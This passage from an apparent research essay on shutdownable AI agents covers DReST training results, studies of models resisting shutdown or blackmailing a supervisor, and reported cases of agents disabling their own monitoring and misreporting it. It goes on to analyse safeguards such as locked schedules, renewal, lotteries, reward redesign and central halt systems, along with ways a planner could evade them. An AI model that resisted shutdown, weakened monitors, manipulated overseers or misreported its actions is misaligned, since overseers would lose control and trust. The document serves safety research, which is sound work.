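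These results do not show that training can produce an inertial agent. Every grid has a default end time and a button that delays it, and a well-trained DReST agent presses the button about half the time. An inertial agent would not press the button, so it would score 0 for Neutrality, the same as an agent that always wanted the shorter run. The researchers considered training agents never to press the button but rejected this because, by their definition, such an agent would prefer the shorter run. To distinguish inertia from that preference, they would need a second set of grids in which the default is the longer run and a button brings the end forward. An inertial agent would ignore the button in both sets.

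### Paying to influence shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small Llama language model with DReST. In 1,000 test questions about runs of different lengths, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse run of either length. When trained with the ordinary reward instead, the model chose the best long run every time.

The models then answered 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but reduced oversight, and it lowered the reward for any given length of run. The model with ordinary training chose to do this 91 percent of the time, and the model with DReST training 47 percent. But a model that had learned to answer at random would do so about half the time, so the result can't show that the DReST model had learned to avoid lowering its reward for a given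 length of run.

The later experiment with larger Qwen and Llama models is more convincing, because training brought both models' average probability of paying well below one half. Paying was Qwen's most likely choice on 59 percent of the questions before training and on less than 1 percent afterwards. For Llama, the share fell from 53 percent to zero. The training questions described only runs whose length was certain, while the test questions gave odds for each length, so the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice. Thornley had argued that training for POST would carry over in this way.

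The researchers also tried questions in which the model could influence shutdown without giving anything up. The trained Qwen model was about as likely to influence it as not, which Neutrality allows. A model trained this way might therefore enter a longer end time in a blank settings file about half the time. The trained Llama model influenced shutdown less often, and tended to leave its shutdown odds unchanged even when changing them would have improved its score for every length.

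None of these questions tested foresight. Each stated the odds and the scores, so the models didn't have to work out what they would do later. The questions were also about the odds of shutdown, not about a setting the model would go on to keep.

### Language models that face a shutdown

Other studies have looked at models without this training. The most thorough, according to Thorstad, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

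Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the prompt told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 percent when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

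Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* used the same setup, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that shutdown had priority. Thorstad adds that in the same follow-up, three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to shut down, or when they said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive would presumably have resisted more after the second message than after the first.

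Uncertainty about which instruction came first is also uncertainty about the default. A model told to solve a list of problems could treat "run until the list is finished" as the schedule people approved, and the shutdown notice as an unexplained change to it. An inertial model would stop if it kept the schedule in force, but it might carry on if it kept the last schedule it was sure a person had approved. So the high resistance rates for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 don't prove that these models lack inertia, but they do show that a designer can't assume a model will accept whatever shutdown time it finds. The test also didn't measure how much output a model would give up to stay on, because resisting didn't require giving up any.

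In another test that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it tried to blackmail the supervisor into canceling. This test is closer to the default-setting stage, because the supervisor could still change the schedule. Defining the baseline as the last approved schedule would not have helped, because the model was trying to get a new schedule approved.

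A model might also interfere with another model's schedule. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that a general aversion to harming other agents could be the cause. If so, a company that lets one AI system set the end times of others could get later end times than it wanted, even if each of those agents was indifferent to how long it ran.

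Comparable shutdown rates for late-2026 models do not seem to be public. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI also warns that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which limits what such results show about their behavior elsewhere.

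### Agents that changed safety settings

Astra was nevertheless involved in one of two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. The cases arose in real work, so they are a different kind of evidence from the tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both. On October 3, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat app, and it took this as a reason to stop the alerts too. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not.

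Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that routine coding instructions allowed them to weaken the safeguards. The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the two incidents among its most severe.

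People put a monitoring setting in place and expect it to stay there, as they do with a shutdown schedule, but these agents did not keep it. The second case is especially close to the problem of choosing a baseline, because the agent had two versions of the program and treated the one without monitoring as correct. If the reference version had contained a two-day limit and the program a one-day limit, the same reasoning would have lengthened the run. The launches with monitoring off are more like stage 1, since the agents determined how the software would run from the start.

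The cases are weaker evidence about motive. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The agents may have followed instructions too zealously, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence, or they may have some tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI is developing tests for such a tendency. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either agent gave up any output to make the change, or that it expected to keep the new setting later.

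An agent can change settings because it reads too much into its instructions, even if it has no preference for long runs and doesn't foresee its own inertia. If it is also inertial, it will keep the new schedule after the mistake. If it tells the operators that it changed nothing, as the second agent did, they will have no reason to offer to restore the old schedule.

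## Safeguards against an agent choosing its own baseline

Operators need to guard against three kinds of influence. An agent with gaps in its preferences may swap the defaults on two machines, which leaves the overall odds of a long run unchanged. An output planner with an added inertia rule may give up up to 2 units to replace S3 with L5. An update, an intruder or another program may change the schedule even when the agent has no motive to, and the agent's inertia then keeps the new schedule in place.

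The simplest safeguard is to set the schedule before the agent starts and store it where the agent can't change it. For the two machines, the operators would enter S3 and L5 in a system that only they can log in to, then launch the agent. The agent could no longer make the swap, and the planner couldn't replace S3 by editing a file.

A message asking "Extend this run?" might catch an accidental reset, but an agent that plans to extend its run would just answer yes. Similarly, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that making people type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop deliberate deletion. A secret password helps prevent both.

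Even if a password protects the schedule, a planner that can talk to the people who have access might persuade them to change it, for example by warning that the job will be worthless if it stops after one day. Locking the schedule for everyone would make that warning useless, but it would also prevent the overseer from correcting a run that someone set to 20 days instead of 2. A company whose agent schedules all its computing work can't keep every end time out of the agent's reach, but it can have a person set the end times for the agent's own runs and those of its copies.

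### Judging one default at a time

Where an agent has to handle defaults, designers could extend inertia to stage 1. The agent would treat the planned schedule as its default and change it only for something it strictly preferred. That isn't enough to prevent the swap, because the agent does strictly prefer the swap to the operators' plan. Designers also have to make it judge each machine's default separately, as if it already knew that it would be working on that machine:

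| Change | Gain with bonus *k* for a long run | Which functions favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine, S3 to L5 | 2 + *k* | those with *k* above −2 |
| New machine, L5 to S4 | −1 − *k* | those with *k* below −1 |
| Both, averaged over the two machines | ½ | all |

The first change is a loss under the function with *k* = −4, and the second is a loss under the function with *k* = 0. The agent has a gap in both cases, so it changes neither default. It would prefer the swap only if it added the two changes together, so that the bonuses canceled out, but the rule forbids this.

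In exchange, the agent misses half a unit per run, an eighth of what it produces under the operators' plan. It can still move from S3 to S4 where both are possible, since that doesn't change the length of the run. It could also tell the operators about the missed gain, who would know whether the old machine can take a second day.

A neutral agent must assume it knows which machine it is on. While it is unsure, it prefers to shorten some of the new machine's runs, because that raises the average output of short runs. If it assumes it is on the new machine, a short run produces 4 units and a long run produces 5, however likely each is, so it has no preference about shortening runs.

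The rule also has to count defaults rather than commands, because a single script could change both end times. The agent would have to predict every default the script affects and judge each one. The rule's strength also depends on the size of the gap, and the agent with *K* = 10 would still replace S3 with a long run worth 14 units.

The planner has no gap, so designers would have to impose the rule on it from outside, as they did at stage 2. The planner would then look for something earlier to influence. If it can't edit the default, it can persuade the person who does. If the rule forbids persuasion, it can do its work in an order that makes stopping after one day look wasteful. Any of these is still worth up to 2 units to it. Accidents are no easier to handle, because an agent that finds L5 in its settings keeps it.

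### Counting only approved schedules

With the last-approved baseline, the agent undoes unapproved changes, including accidental resets, the swap, and an intruder's edits to the settings. The agent won't detect an intruder who steals the overseer's password and approves a long run in her name.

The agent can still argue for the swap, and under the unanimity test the operators' approval would be worth up to half a unit per run to it. Arguing does little harm if the agent says openly what it wants, since the operators can answer that the old machine overheats. A planner has more to gain, and making it obedient doesn't remove its motive. Benavoli and colleagues rank the shutdown instruction above any amount of output, but a planner that will obey either instruction still produces 2 more units if told to run for two days. The ranking would also have to cover attempts to influence which instruction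 people give.

Approval works less well when the agent knows things that the approver doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI assistant that shares the human's goals exactly. In one example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code for the job is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

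| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Even a perfectly helpful assistant therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human.

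The obvious remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the assistant defer less often. The problem disappears if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, because the human can then safely make every decision. An agent asking for a longer run should therefore send its full records, if the overseer has time to read them. The model assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that the two interact only once, so it leaves out the fatigue of approving the same agent's requests every day.

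### Shutting down unless people renew

Operators could also make shutdown the default and require a person to renew each run. Suppose people forget to act one time in twenty. If the agent runs until someone stops it, 5 percent of the jobs that should end after one day continue into a second, which could destroy the old machine. If it stops unless someone renews it, 5 percent of the jobs that should continue end early, and each early stop on the new machine loses 1 unit of output.

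If the agent has to request each renewal, it can carry out half of the swap by not requesting one for the new machine, which then stops after one day. It would still need someone to renew the old machine. If a person starts every renewal according to the operators' own plan, the agent has no part in deciding whether either machine is renewed.

A planner can respond by becoming hard to replace. According to *Human Control* (2023), an agent that always obeys shutdown requests, and makes sure people request shutdown when they need to, may still avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable". If stopping the agent would do enough damage, people no longer need to request shutdown. Suppose the planner gives up half a unit on the first day to store its results in a format only it can read. If it stops that evening, the operators lose everything it made, so they renew. The planner ends up with 4.5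 units instead of 3, without anyone breaking a rule. Operators can reduce this risk by insisting on results they can use at the end of each day, although some jobs can't be divided that way.

Renewal also gives intruders a new way to stop the agent, since they only have to block the renewals. This is a nuisance for an agent that sorts files, but it could be dangerous for one that controls a cooling system. An agent like that would need a way to hand over control safely before it stopped.

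### Drawing the default by lot

If nobody has a good reason to prefer one run length over another, the operators could toss a coin before each run to decide. This takes the choice away from both the agent and a developer who earns more from long runs. The operators have to make the toss where the agent can't affect it, and decide in advance what each result means. They also have to fix the list of possible schedules, or someone could add more long ones.

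Even with a fair coin, the agent can make an odds-preserving change if it learns the result before choosing its machine. It can use the old machine for long runs and the new one for short runs. Half of its runs are then long and its short runs produce 4 units each, as in the swap. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar trick in chess. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The operators therefore also have to assign the machine before the toss.

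Tossing a coin also makes no use of what the operators know. If the old machine overheats on the second day, a fair toss will overheat it in half of its runs. A compromise is to follow the operators' plan with 99% probability and toss a coin otherwise, so that the old machine would overheat in about one run in 200. Every run then has some chance of each length, and under that condition a neutral agent strictly refuses to give anything up to shift the odds. Thornley argues that competent agents believe every run has such a chance anyway, but the compromise would make that belief true.

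### Removing the path from decision to reward

The safeguards so far try to stop the planner from acting on its motive but leave the motive intact. Several researchers at DeepMind and Oxford have worked on removing the motive. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's decision, through the things the decision affects, to the agent's reward. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could change its expected reward by influencing that thing, apart from any other effects of its decision. They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

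The main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making those opinions more predictable. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

The output planner has the same kind of path, and a similar change removes it:

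```
BEFORE   edits to settings --> default schedule --> total output = reward

AFTER    edits to settings --> default schedule
         work done         --> output predicted for
                               the planned schedule = reward
```

If the operators planned S3, the planner's reward is now what its work would have produced in one day. Getting L5 adds nothing to that reward, so the planner no longer has a reason to give up 2 units.

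Designers need a good prediction for this to work. Everitt and colleagues warn that their click model must predict the original user's behavior and exclude the effect of earlier posts. For schedules, the corresponding mistake would be to predict one-day output from the records of agents that had already extended their runs. Designers also have to know every arrow in the diagram. If the program that calculates the reward reads the planned schedule from a file the planner can edit, the path remains. Everitt and colleagues add that designers often know the arrows because they built the system, but that diagrams handle changing relationships badly. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so one worth 2 units looks the same as one worth a thousandth of a unit.

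The method assumes a single scale of reward, which the planner has but an agent with gaps lacks. If the method were applied to each of that agent's utility functions separately, it would find an incentive to change S3 to L5 only under those with *k* above −2, and the agent as a whole has no preference for that change. Incentives also differ from intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from the extra control. A diagram could therefore show that an agent stood to gain from switching off its monitoring, but not that it did so for that reason.

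### Ignoring effects that pass through the schedule

Farquhar and colleagues leave the world as it is and change how training evaluates each action. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A shutdown schedule fits this description fairly well. In training, the designers score the agent's action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action, such as leaving the settings alone:

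```
agent's action --> work done ---------> output
default action --> default schedule --> output
```

The calculation still uses S3, so an action that replaces S3 with L5 now scores 3 units, minus whatever the agent gave up to make the change. The two-machine swap doesn't raise the score either, because its half-unit gain comes entirely through the schedules. If the agent gives up nothing to make the swap, it is indifferent between swapping and not swapping, and inertia leads it to follow the operators.

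In a small test of this method, the agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while the agent with the new objective takes the long way.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time. When a random action knocked the person into the river, the agent took the short way and collected the 10 points. They argue that this is often what we want, because the harm has already happened and the agent should adapt. An agent trained this way would also adapt if the overseer shortened its run. But if an update mistakenly reset S3 to L5, the agent would plan for two days and have no reason to report the mistake.

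The method also requires the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. In a second test, with simulated recommendations, the new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that chose a faster software setup that happened to come with a long schedule would affect the schedule by accident. Storing the schedule separately would make it more stable, so the two safeguards work better together.

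Designers have to decide in advance what is delicate and what the default action is. They also have to estimate what would have happened after that action, which experiments can't determine beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designers trust. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freeze it at its current value. Freezing is the easiest option for a schedule, which shouldn't change much on its own.

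### Learning the schedule without influencing it

Some agents start without a schedule and have to find out what people want. Armstrong and colleagues ask when such an agent can affect the answer. In their example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking has a reward of 10 and medicine has a reward of 1.

Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change the expected result, as when each parent is equally likely to give either answer. A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning the result depends only on facts outside the agent's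 control. This holds if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the answer without changing it.

```
RIGGABLE          whom the agent asks --> answer --> schedule

UNINFLUENCEABLE   facts already settled --> schedule
                  whom the agent asks   --> what the agent knows about it
```

Suppose that, if asked for the shutdown schedule, the overseer would say one day and the operator two. A planner that must ask will ask the operator, and would give up as much as 2 units to do so. A planner might also avoid asking. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It learned not to ask and went straight for the money. This earned 4.9 points by its own calculation, but lost 0.1 by the reward its parents would have named.

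An unriggable process can still allow the swap. In the chess example, the agent plays for a white win half the time whether or not it reverses the rewards, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent always plays to lose. The swap similarly leaves the chance of a long run at one half. An uninfluenceable process rules out both the reversal and the swap, because each machine's schedule is then a fact the agent can't change.

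Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate this with an example about an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to follow the instruction that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't change it. If the instruction will go in an hour from now, the agent can write its own. Designers can prevent this by telling the agent to follow the instruction that would have gone in if nobody had switched the agent on, because a note it writes itself then has no effect.

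The two safe envelopes correspond to the deployment and never-acted baselines, under which the agent reversed the overseer's correction. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The last-approved baseline respects corrections, so anyone who can persuade the overseer can rig it. If people are free to change the schedule, designers can't keep the agent from influencing it unless they also keep the agent from influencing those people.

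### Who can stop an agent in practice

OpenAI's public documents partly describe who controls an agent's stopping conditions. Its Model Spec lets an assistant propose a time limit for a task but leaves approval to the user or developer. In November 2026, the company described a central halt system for research. According to its *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

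A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alert or pause a job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

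If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This resembles renewal, since jobs need fresh permission to continue, but a machine grants that permission without a person's approval, so a job that nobody has flagged keeps running. A planner optimizing for a long run would stop itself by disabling Control Room, but it would gain by avoiding the monitors. The agents that switched off safety monitoring in October 2026 show why the system also needs to detect when a monitor stops reporting.

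Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. If it has lengthened another program's run, someone still has to find the change and restore the approved schedule. A monitor might notice the two-machine swap in the agent's reasoning, but a count of long and short runs would look normal.

Other safeguards limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without internet access and that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. People set that stopping condition beforehand. The agent can trigger it but isn't supposed to be able to change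 it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It calls full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star". The documentation requirement would resemble renewal because developers would have to justify continuing, but it would apply to whole training runs rather than to each job's end time.

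The table compares the safeguards when operators use each one alone:

| Safeguard | Odds-preserving swap | Planner with complete preferences | Accidents and other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule fixed first, out of the agent's reach | prevents it | prevents direct changes; the planner may still persuade people | keeps out stray updates, but also preserves people's mistakes if nobody can correct them |
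| Inertia applied to each default separately | prevents it, and misses half a unit per run | shifts its efforts to earlier acts | none; the agent keeps what it finds |
| Only approved schedules count | undoes it, unless people approve it | shifts its efforts to the approvers | repairs resets, but accepts approvals made with a stolen password |
| Shutdown unless people renew | prevents it if people start every renewal | may make itself indispensable | forgetting leads to an early stop; outsiders can block renewals |
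| Lottery | prevents it if the machine is assigned before the toss | prevents it if the agent can't affect the draw or the list of schedules | no party chooses, but the draw ignores good reasons too |
| Reward that doesn't depend on changes to the schedule | removes the gain | removes the motive if designers find every path | none; the agent may make use of an accident |
| Uninfluenceable schedule | prevents it | removes the motive | undoes intruders' changes, but also the overseer's corrections |
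| Central halt system | stops it only if a monitor notices | stops the job within 35 seconds of a decision | stops output if the system fails, but doesn't restore old schedules |
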